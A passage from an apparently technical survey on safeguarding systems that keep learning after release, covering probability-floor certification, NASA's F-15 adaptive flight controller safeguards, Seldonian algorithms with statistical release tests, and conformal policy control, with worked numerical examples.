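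Successful updates also changed the model's other abilities. Five updated models scored 2.5 to 7.1 points lower than the released versions on HellaSwag, a passage-completion test, but all five scored higher on a test of science questions.

Liu and colleagues claim that an operator can discard the update and return to the exact model that the auditors examined. They do not claim that tests of the released model remain valid for the updated one. Discarding the update is the same safeguard as deleting all of an agent's memory. It can reverse a bad update, but someone has to notice the problem first.

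### Certifying each prediction

A box must be safe for every set of weights it contains, including many the learner will never reach. Checking the model's actual prediction each time it runs avoids this requirement. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this for graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. It keeps the original network frozen and uses that network's predictions to limit how far a learned update can change its internal calculations.

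The guarantee sets a floor under each probability. If the original network gives class c a probability of p_old(c), the updated prediction must satisfy

p_new(c) ≥ e^(−H) · p_old(c) for every class c.

In the main experiment, H is 1, so no class can lose more than about 63% of its original probability. A class that started at 0.9 still has a probability of at least 0.33.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the floor also implies a ceiling. With H = 1, a class to which the original network gave almost no probability can rise to about 63%, enough to become the chosen answer. With H = 0.01, it cannot exceed about 1%. Unlike a certified box, this bound limits what the updated system can acquire, and it applies to every input, including inputs unlike any in the old data. It also holds when the update depends on the whole history. But a low H blocks good changes as well as bad ones, because the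 ceiling applies even when the original network was wrong.

A second limit applies to each call, which in the main experiment is one run of the network to classify 4,096 research papers by subject. For each paper, the method takes the logarithm of the largest factor by which any class's probability has fallen. The average of these logarithms over the call may not exceed 0.05, so at most 204 of the 4,096 papers can use the full allowance of 1. The average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, therefore cannot increase by more than 0.05, whatever the correct classes are.

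Enforcing these limits requires bounding how much a change inside the network can affect the final prediction. The network has 32 layers, and the update can intervene in the last 16. For each intervention, the method bounds how much the original network's remaining layers, the "reference tail", could magnify it. The method calculates these bounds for states close to those the network passed through. A bound that held for all possible inputs would be too loose to be useful, because it would allow a change to grow by a factor of 1.386 per layer, or about 185 over 16 layers. A separate checker then recalculates the bounds and adds them up. If the total is within the limits, the system releases the new prediction. If not, it uses the original network's predictions for the whole call.

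The guarantee holds however bad the update is, as long as the bounds and the checker are correct. It does not cover whether the update helps, which was tested on 2,048 calls. The table gives the average reduction in loss, the number of calls in which the loss rose by more than 0.002, and the running time compared with the original network alone.

| Method | Average reduction in loss | Calls that got worse by more than 0.002 | Running time |
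|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-Tail Trust, call limit 0.05 | 0.0065 | 12 | 1.42 |
| Reference-Tail Trust, call limit 0.002 | 0.0020 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Corrector applied to the original's output | 0.0056 | 14 | 1.25 |
| Update without the guarantee | 0.0039 | 159 | 2.18 |

The system fell back on the original network in only seven calls. A call limit of 0.002 guarantees that loss cannot increase by more than 0.002, but it also removes most of the benefit.

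All these reductions are small, and much of the benefit is available without certifying anything inside the network. The corrector in the table runs the original network once, adjusts its final probabilities and applies the same floor. It achieved 86% of the reduction in loss in less time. A simpler rule mixes 37% of the original prediction with 63% of any other prediction, and the mixture always satisfies the floor for H = 1. This requires running both networks, but it can be faster than Reference-Tail Trust. When the update was a completely retrained network, running the two networks one after the other took 2.00 times as long as running the original alone, while Reference-Tail Trust took 2.24 times as long.

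The floor would have to be much stricter for a system that makes many predictions in a row. A language model makes a separate prediction for each token, so the permitted factors multiply. With H = 1 per token, the probability of a particular 20-token refusal could fall by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Limiting that fall to a factor of e would require H = 0.05 per token.

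## Screening the data of a learning flight controller

A screen limits the data a learner receives and leaves the learning rule alone, as with the valve that accepted only readings between −0.4 and 0.4, whereas a certified region limits the learner's weights whatever data arrive. Screening was hard in NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System. The project put a neural network that learned in flight aboard a modified F-15 fighter, to help the pilot keep control after damage changed how the aircraft flew.

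Systems of this kind "cannot be certified using traditional testing and proving methods", according to Mili, Jiang and colleagues (2004), in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems*, because those methods rely on assumptions that the systems violate. They proposed a framework for reasoning about learners that draws on refinement calculus, a theory of what it means for a program to satisfy a specification. Sheldon and Mili (2004), in *Characterizing Software Quality Assurance Methods*, set out a related scheme that writes every verification result in one form:

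P(S ⊒ R | A) = p.

This means that system S satisfies specification R with probability p, provided that assumption A holds. For a test, A is the assumption that the test conditions are at least as demanding as real use. For a proof, p is 1 and A is the assumption that the real environment matches the proof's description of it. A screen is meant to make A true. For the screened valve, R requires the valve to stay shut, p is 1, and A is the assumption that every reading lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

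The scheme also combines results. If the system meets each of two specifications with probability 0.99, and these events are independent, it meets both with probability 0.98. Independence is doubtful for a learning system, because one bad update can break several specifications at once. With 100 such specifications, the probability of meeting them all is 37% if the events are independent, but could be anything from 0 to 99% if they are not.

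### A boundary around normal flight

The F-15 carried a network, trained and frozen before flight, that supplied numbers describing how the aircraft responds to its controls. During flight, another program estimated the same numbers from the aircraft's motion. The learning network received the differences between the two sets of numbers and learned to predict them, so that the controller could correct for them.

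Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues at West Virginia University designed safeguards for this network in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. A novelty detector checks the data for anything unlike normal flight and can block it. A stability monitor tracks whether the learning is settling. Another filter keeps unsafe adjustments from reaching the controller.

The detector learns from normal data alone, since nobody can collect examples of every possible failure. In its simplest form it finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal points x₁, …, xₙ, with centre a and radius R. It accepts a new point z if

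‖z − a‖² ≤ R².

A sphere can include empty space. If the normal readings cluster around 1 and 9, the smallest interval that holds them also accepts 5, which never occurred. The detector therefore measures similarity by K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which is 1 for identical points and near 0 for distant ones. The test becomes

1 − 2 Σ αᵢK(z, xᵢ) + Σ αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ R²,

where the weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are zero for most points. With one normal point at 1, another at 9 and s = 2, each weight is ½ and R² is 0.5. The left-hand side is 0.5 at either point but about 1.46 at 5, so the detector now flags 5. Engineers can also move the boundary outward, which makes the detector miss more abnormal points. Liu and colleagues note that each application needs its own tests to set this threshold.

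The monitor computes four numbers that measure how badly the network's internal map fits the incoming data. They resemble the Lyapunov functions in stability proofs, but the monitor only checks whether the numbers fall during one flight, without proving anything in advance.

### Two simulated failures

Liu and colleagues tested the detector and monitor on an F-15 simulator that produced 20 frames of data a second. Each frame held seven numbers: four sensor readings and three of the differences that the network had to learn. They fitted the boundary to 800 frames, or 40 seconds, of normal flight. Then they simulated two failures in separate ten-second runs, with each failure occurring at frame 100 of 200. In one run, the left stabilator, a movable tail surface, stuck at +3 degrees. In the other, the right aileron, a wing surface that rolls the aircraft, lost half its area.

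The detector gave its highest novelty scores after frame 100 in both runs, and the scores were higher for the damaged aileron than for the stuck stabilator. The monitor's four numbers also jumped at frame 100. They approached zero again within about 50 frames, or two and a half seconds, with the stuck stabilator, but took longer with the damaged aileron.

Two failures and one stretch of normal flight reveal little about false alarms. Forty seconds can include only a few speeds, heights and manoeuvres, so the detector might flag an ordinary turn that was missing from them. A low reading on the monitor means only that the network fits its data. If a broken sensor supplies that data, the network can still learn a wrong model of the aircraft. Liu and colleagues leave it to an engineer to judge whether the adaptation is good enough for the aircraft as a whole.

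### Damage and bad data both look abnormal

In these runs, the monitor showed the network adapting to the failures, so the network must have kept learning from frames like those the detector had flagged. The experiment therefore demonstrated detection and adaptation, but not a filter that blocks all abnormal data.

Such a filter would restrict the network to the kind of data that engineers had tested, as an auditor wants, but it would defeat the network's purpose by preventing it from learning about the damage. A looser boundary would let the network learn about the damage, but also from faulty sensors. Moving the threshold cannot solve this if damage and bad data lie equally far from normal flight. The simulations also suggest that a strict filter would be most likely to reject data from the worst damage, because the aileron data lay further outside the boundary than the stabilator data.

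*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) loosens the filter selectively. Its detector distinguishes passing disturbances from failures by how long the abnormal data last and how abnormal they are. The filter blocks the disturbances and lets the network learn from the failures. This helps with a burst of noise, but the detector needs time to distinguish the two, and the pilot needs help quickly after a failure. The filter could also let the network learn from a permanently broken sensor or a long disturbance, such as the electrical fault on the X-15-3, because both can produce lasting abnormal data.

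Another safeguard, described in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system* (Liu, 2005), checks the network's output by attaching a confidence score to each prediction. The score correctly indicated poor fits where data were sparse or the network had not learned enough. But data about a damaged aircraft are always sparse at first, so a controller that ignored low-confidence predictions would tend to ignore the network just after the damage.

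Unfamiliar data can also trigger learning instead of blocking it. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) built a framework that does this for the US Navy, which wants software to track activity on ships' decks. They tested it on images of rotated digits. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees identified every image correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining on the incoming images extended the system's working range when the rotation changed slowly, but made little difference when it changed quickly, which is closer to what happens when an aircraft is suddenly damaged.

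### Normal inputs that add up

Even a perfect boundary on single inputs may not limit what a long series of them can teach. The valve's screen worked because its rule averaged the readings. Suppose the rule added them up instead:

w ← w + 0.1x.

With the same screen, 13 readings of 0.4, all normal, bring w to 0.52, and the valve opens. To rule this out, an auditor needs an invariant that holds for every sequence of permitted readings, which a detector that checks one frame at a time does not provide. The stability monitor may not help either, because a network that drifts slowly can fit its data well at every step.

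A later version of the F-15 network behaved similarly on a small scale. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, report simulator tests in which an engineering pilot flew the aircraft with no failure. Four of the network's weights for yaw kept growing throughout each test. They stayed small and had only a minor effect, but the tests could not show where the growth would end.

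### Flights with the network's output disconnected

When NASA first flew the learning network, in the summer of 2003, the network learned in flight but could not affect the aircraft. The system recorded its output and sent it to the ground without passing it to the controller. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes how the engineers screened the network's data. They checked each estimate's likely error, how much information supported it and whether it persisted. The network did not use any estimate that failed these checks.

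These checks assess how reliable an estimate is, not how normal it is, so they can admit a large change if the evidence for it is good. An old mistake provided a test. Engineers had trained the frozen network on data for the wrong shape of engine nozzle, and discovered the mistake only after flights in 1999. When the project resumed, they left the error in place to see if the learning system would find it. During a 15-second manoeuvre that moved the control surfaces at different frequencies, the system estimated that one number governing pitch was off by more than 50%, and a second manoeuvre gave almost the same correction. In simulation, the corrections improved the aircraft's predicted handling.

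The checks were not perfect. For another number, the accepted estimates gave a correction of 0.0017 in one manoeuvre and 0.0030 in the other, although both were small relative to the number itself. The engineers had also cut the numbers they estimated from 26 to 13, because the pilot's inputs moved several surfaces together, which made each surface's effect hard to separate from the others.

### Flights with the network in control

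In 2006 NASA let a different network adjust the controls as it learned. This one had a stability proof, which according to Larson and colleagues guaranteed that its weights and the aircraft's tracking error would stay bounded. The engineers still placed limits on it, because a bounded error can be too large for an aircraft and the network ran on a single experimental computer with no backup.

They worried most about a fault that would drive the control surfaces hard to one side. At first they planned to return to the conventional controller whenever the aircraft exceeded set limits on measurements such as acceleration and rotation rate. In one simulated fault, this plan switched the network off at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. Another simulated fault caused a roll but never triggered the limits.

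The engineers replaced this plan with a "floating limiter". The network's command can change at any speed inside a window, which moves slowly to follow it. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows it down and signals the network to stop learning. If the command stays at the edge for between a tenth and a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the conventional controller takes over. In the simulated fault that had reached 10.5 g, the new limiter held the aircraft to about 2.3 g. The engineers tested the limiter by inserting a fault at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs.

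The limiter restricts the network's output regardless of what data the network has learned from, so it doesn't need to recognise bad data. But it faces the same trade-off. In some simulations of the largest failures, it switched the network off during the manoeuvre or almost as soon as the network engaged. The engineers had also planned the failures themselves, so they were able to choose the speed of the window separately for each type and size of failure, and to loosen it for a few seconds after the failure began.

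*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes further precautions. Pilots tested the learning at a single flight condition, 20,000 feet and three quarters of the speed of sound. The engineers approved only manoeuvres that they expected to load the structure to no more than 70% of its design limit, although the load on the ailerons reached 84% at times. They froze the left stabilator no more than 4 degrees from its trim position, the setting for steady flight, because a larger offset could have jolted the aircraft if the experiment switched off. Switching off also gave the pilots back a working stabilator, which would not be possible if the stabilator were really damaged.

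The table shows two pilots' ratings of the aircraft from holding a precise position in formation. Lower ratings are better, and those below 4 fall in the best of the levels test pilots use.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning: pitch | Pilot B, learning: roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim position | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
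| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The network did not help consistently, and in two cases Pilot B found that the aircraft rocked from side to side. The pilots were also learning. Pilot A had rated the first row's failure 5 on a first attempt without the network, and 3 on a later flight.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, traced the rocking to a screen on the learning data. To stop the network from reacting to every small error, the engineers had given it dead zones, set at 120% of the errors in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. In flight, the network learned a weight that reduced unwanted pitching but spoiled the roll response. According to a model of the aircraft, a larger value of another weight would have corrected this, but the network never learned that value because the roll errors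 stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was rocking. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone but warn against making the network too sensitive.

The novelty detector would block data that are too unusual, and the dead zone blocked errors that were too ordinary, so both can exclude data that the learner needs. The flights also illustrate the problem with sequences. The two pilots flew the same task with the same failures, but their different control movements left the network with different weights, and the rocking occurred only with Pilot B.

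NASA later redesigned the network. Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the earlier version gave little or no help with failed control surfaces and that the new one did better.

### A controller that learned from nothing

A more recent experiment restricted the learner's whole history. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz et al., 2024) describes tests of a reinforcement learning controller aboard a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, in November 2022 and August 2023. The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft. For roughly the first 20 seconds, it moved the control surfaces in a preset pattern and fitted a simple model to the aircraft's response. It then used the model to learn how to follow a target rate of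 pitch or roll.

The researchers let the controller move the surfaces for only one axis at a time and held the others still. A computer generated the targets, so no pilot interacted with the controller. The researchers also limited airspace and speed, and after each trial they erased everything the controller had learned. In the published examples, a trial lasted less than two minutes. The controller therefore learned from only a short history each time, starting from the same known state.

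Sixteen of the 21 trials met the researchers' requirements. In two of the five failures, a short history of planned inputs led the controller to learn a model with the signs reversed, so it expected the aircraft to respond in the opposite direction.

All five failures were among the first ten trials, in which the controller learned in separate stages and then held its settings constant. The next 11 trials, in which it kept learning throughout, all succeeded. By then the researchers had used the early trials to improve the inputs and the length of each stage, so these results don't show that continuous learning is safer.

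The controller also worked with the landing gear lowered and the flaps extended, although its response oscillated slightly with the flaps fully out. But the pilots made each change and steadied the aircraft before the trial began, and the controller then learned from scratch. The trials therefore did not test how it would respond to a sudden change in the aircraft after it had learned, which is what NASA's network was meant to handle.

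All these aircraft were experimental, with pilots ready to take over. For aircraft in ordinary service, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that are frozen at approval, which excludes learning in operation. Under this guidance, a manufacturer could still collect data in flight, as NASA did in 2003, and retrain the model on the ground, but it would have to seek approval for the retrained model as a new version.

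## Learning algorithms that test a solution before releasing it

A learning algorithm can include its own approval step, in which it tests a new solution and keeps the old one if the new one fails. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives a general definition of such algorithms and calls them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

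Let a(D) be the solution, such as a trained model, that algorithm a learns from the data set D. The user supplies a function g, which is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and a probability δ. The algorithm is Seldonian if

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable. An algorithm that always returns this result meets the definition, so designers also have to make the result rare. Returning no solution makes most sense when an older solution can stay in use.

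The probability refers to the random choice of data. With δ at 5%, at most one run in 20, on average, releases an unacceptable solution. However, fewer than 95% of the released solutions may be acceptable. If 1,000 runs all produced candidates that were slightly too harmful, the algorithm might release 50 of them, and every released solution would be unacceptable.

### How the test works

The simplest version goes as follows:

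1. Put 20% of the data in one set and 80% in another.
2. Use the first set to choose one candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the second set to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's rate of harm.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return No Solution Found.

Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that at most 5% of outputs are harmful. The upper bound is the measured rate plus the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, calculated with the same formula as for a certified box. With 30 harmful outputs in 1,000, the bound is 3% + 3.9% = 6.9%, so the algorithm does not release the candidate. With 300 in 10,000, the bound is 3% + 1.2% = 4.2%, so it does. At a measured rate of 3%, a candidate needs about 3,750 test cases to pass.

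The candidate, like a certified box, must not depend on the test data. If an algorithm tried 20 unacceptable candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, and released any that passed, it would release an unacceptable solution 64% of the time.

The proof does not depend on how the algorithm found its candidate, so it covers a neural network as well as a straight line. An auditor can check the steps before any data arrive. The guarantee concerns behaviour rather than weights, and the test needs less data than the Two-Gate rule of Wang and colleagues.

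Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. When each output is either harmful or harmless, an exact binomial calculation is also valid. For 30 harmful outputs in 1,000, it gives a bound of about 4.1%. An algorithm that used this bound could release the candidate that it would reject using Hoeffding's inequality.

Thomas and colleagues often use Student's t-test instead, which needs less data but is only approximately valid for most data. They call these algorithms quasi-Seldonian. On simulated job applicants, the version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 records before it returned a solution more often than not, while the version with the t-test needed about 10,000.

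### Predicting grades and adjusting insulin

In their first experiment on real data, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with average errors that differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then required, with 95% confidence, that this difference be no more than 0.05. Three versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm produced differences of 0.01 to 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

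An ordinary regression with a penalty on the gap could also meet the limit, but only with the right penalty weight. A weight of 1 gave a gap of 0.04, and a weight of 0.1 gave 0.26. The user would not have known in advance which weight to choose.

The quasi-Seldonian algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out just one student, so the runs used almost identical data. A second experiment tested the guarantee better. The researchers predicted whether students would average at least 3.0, using five definitions of fairness and 250 random samples at each sample size. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition, whereas two existing fairness methods each failed under at least one. In some cases with small samples, however, the Seldonian algorithms lost accuracy or frequently returned no solution.

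The insulin experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. A formula with two adjustable numbers calculated a simulated diabetic patient's insulin dose before each meal. A doctor would give a range for each number, and the algorithm could narrow these ranges in 27 ways. Low blood sugar must not become more common, again with 95% confidence.

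In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never chose a change that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm first made changes with about a month of data, and with about five months it always made one. It began making changes often at around 75 days, roughly when the standard algorithm became 95% safe, so the guarantee caused little delay.

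The perfect record depended partly on an approximate model of the patient, which the researchers used to reduce noise in the estimates. Without this model, the algorithm made some harmful changes, though in well under 5% of trials.

### Harms outside the limit

The insulin algorithm also increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, because the researchers had not set a limit on it. When they limited high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned no solution in any trial. They checked all 27 options and found that each one either broke the new limit or made the treatment worse overall. The algorithm therefore protected the patient only from the harm that the user had specified. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

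The user must also be able to measure the harm. If reviewers miss half of all harmful outputs, a measured rate of 3% means a true rate of 6%, and a larger sample will not correct the error.

The data must be i.i.d., and the deployed solution must face the same distribution. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez separate claims that rely on such assumptions from claims that hold for every input, such as their probability floor. They found that 12 of 2,048 tested calls got noticeably worse, and infer with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 0.95%. This assumes that future calls come independently from the same source as the tested ones.

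### Testing every update

A Seldonian test covers one fixed solution. If the system keeps learning after release, each new learned state is a new solution and needs its own test. Thomas and colleagues point out that running the algorithm k times raises the permitted probability of an unacceptable release from δ to as much as kδ.

At one update every two hours, Cursor Tab is retrained 4,380 times a year. If each test were allowed a 5% chance of error, the guarantee would permit an average of 219 unacceptable releases a year. To keep the chance of even one such release in a year below 5%, the developers could divide that 5% equally among the tests, allowing each about 0.001%. With a measured harm rate of 3% and a limit of 5%, each test would then need about 14,200 cases instead of 3,750.

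The developers could continue indefinitely by allowing a total of 2.5% for the first year, 1.25% for the second, and so on. Tests in the tenth year would each need about 22,900 cases. The number of cases grows slowly, but every test needs fresh ones, and someone has to judge whether each output was harmful. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (Tran, 2026) describes a learner that keeps its approved state when an update fails a check. Tran notes that repeated checks on the same control set show only that the updates passed on that set.

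If the evidence for each decision does not grow, limiting the total error can block almost all improvements. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies gates that classify each proposed change as safe or unsafe. It proves that, for a broad class of schedules whose error allowances add up to a finite total, the gate must eventually accept almost no improvements. If the total is not finite, unsafe changes can accumulate. The paper contrasts such gates with verifiers, which can keep accepting useful changes.

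Developers could also accept a weaker guarantee. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) argues that limiting the chance of accepting even one bad update can block too many good ones. It proposes controlling a "false evolution rate" instead, modelled on the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted findings that are false when scientists test many hypotheses at once. If developers held the expected share of bad updates among those accepted at 5% and accepted 1,000 updates, they should expect up to about 50 bad ones. That may be tolerable if each bad update does limited damage and the developers can reverse it.

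### Shifts with known limits

A test can allow for a change in the data if someone knows what kind of change to expect. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes how Giguere and colleagues extended Seldonian algorithms to changes in the mix of people. The user gives either the exact proportions after deployment or a range for each one. The algorithm then calculates its upper bound for those proportions and returns no model if the bound is too high.

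Suppose the test shows, with the required confidence, that at most 3% of outputs are harmful for experienced users and at most 7% for new users. If a quarter of users are new, the overall bound is 4%. It reaches 5% when half are new, so the algorithm can release the model if the algorithm's user can guarantee that new users will never be in the majority. This assumes that the rates within each group stay the same, which would be false if, for example, new users began asking different questions.

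Allowing for such changes can lead to more refusals. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) compares its own method with Shifty, a method of this kind. Shifty returned no solution in up to five of ten runs at some settings. The paper excludes those runs, so the comparison does not show what is lost when Shifty refuses.

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) assumes less about how the distribution changes. It lets an adversary pick the new distribution from within a bounded region and calculates how unfair a policy could become. The bounds can cover changes that the policy itself causes. A simple version applies to the earlier test of 10,000 outputs, which gave a bound of 4.2% on the harm rate. If the shift changes no event's probability by more than 0.8 percentage points, the harm rate stays within 5%. That is a very small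 shift, and the test data alone cannot show that future shifts will be so small.

### Policies that change their own data

A policy that chooses actions also determines much of the data it will later learn from. Suppose a coding agent makes careful repairs 90% of the time and quick repairs 10% of the time, and that 1% of careful repairs and 20% of quick ones break something. Its overall failure rate is 2.9%. If an update leads the agent to make quick repairs half the time, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, even though the failure rate for each kind of repair stays the same. A test on the old records would miss this increase unless it accounted for the new mix of repairs.

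*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses old records to estimate a new policy's failure rate before the policy is deployed. The consequences of the agent's actions are unknown, but the probability that it takes each action is known. The method therefore weights each record by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to take the same action. Here, each quick repair counts five times and each careful one about 0.56 times.

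The method then limits how far the new policy can depart from the safe one. It makes the probability of each action a proportional to

min(π_new(a), β · π_safe(a)).

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. With β = 1, the coding agent makes quick repairs 17% of the time and has a failure rate of 4.2%. With β = 2, it makes quick repairs 29% of the time and has a failure rate of 6.4%. A 5% limit on the failure rate allows a β of up to about 1.33.

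In practice, the method chooses β using a finite set of records. It starts with the smallest β and increases it until the estimated risk, including an allowance for one unseen case with the greatest possible harm, exceeds the limit. If it instead estimated the risk for every β and took the largest that looked safe, it would tend to pick one whose risk it had underestimated.

For a limit α and a greatest possible harm B, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected harm is at most

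α + max(α, B − α) · ε.

Here ε measures the relative change in β if one record were replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5.95%. The theorem requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

This guarantee is weaker than a Seldonian one because it limits only the average over possible sets of records. One set in 20 could produce a policy that always does harm, provided the others produced harmless policies.

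The cap also limits what the agent can learn. With β = 1 in the example, no action can become more than 1.67 times as likely as under the safe policy, so an action that the safe policy takes once in a million times stays extremely rare. An auditor cannot know in advance which β the data will allow but could require a maximum, which would restrict useful changes as much as a strict probability floor does.

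Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed sequences of 32 symbols, a stand-in for designing proteins. Without control, over 80% of the model's proposals were eventually infeasible, meaning they broke the rules of the task. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, a learner chose which records to study from three data sets. The method kept violations at the 20% limit, and in some cases the learner made more accurate predictions than without control.

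The method may be harder to apply to long texts, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply. If an update makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the whole text becomes about 145 times as likely. A few old records could then dominate the estimate.

The method also requires a safe starting policy and a stable distribution of contexts, meaning the situations or requests that the agent faces. It accounts for changes in the agent's answers but not for changes in what people ask because of those answers. If the coding agent's quick repairs encouraged programmers to give it riskier jobs, the old records would underestimate the harm. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur, which would require data collected after deployment.
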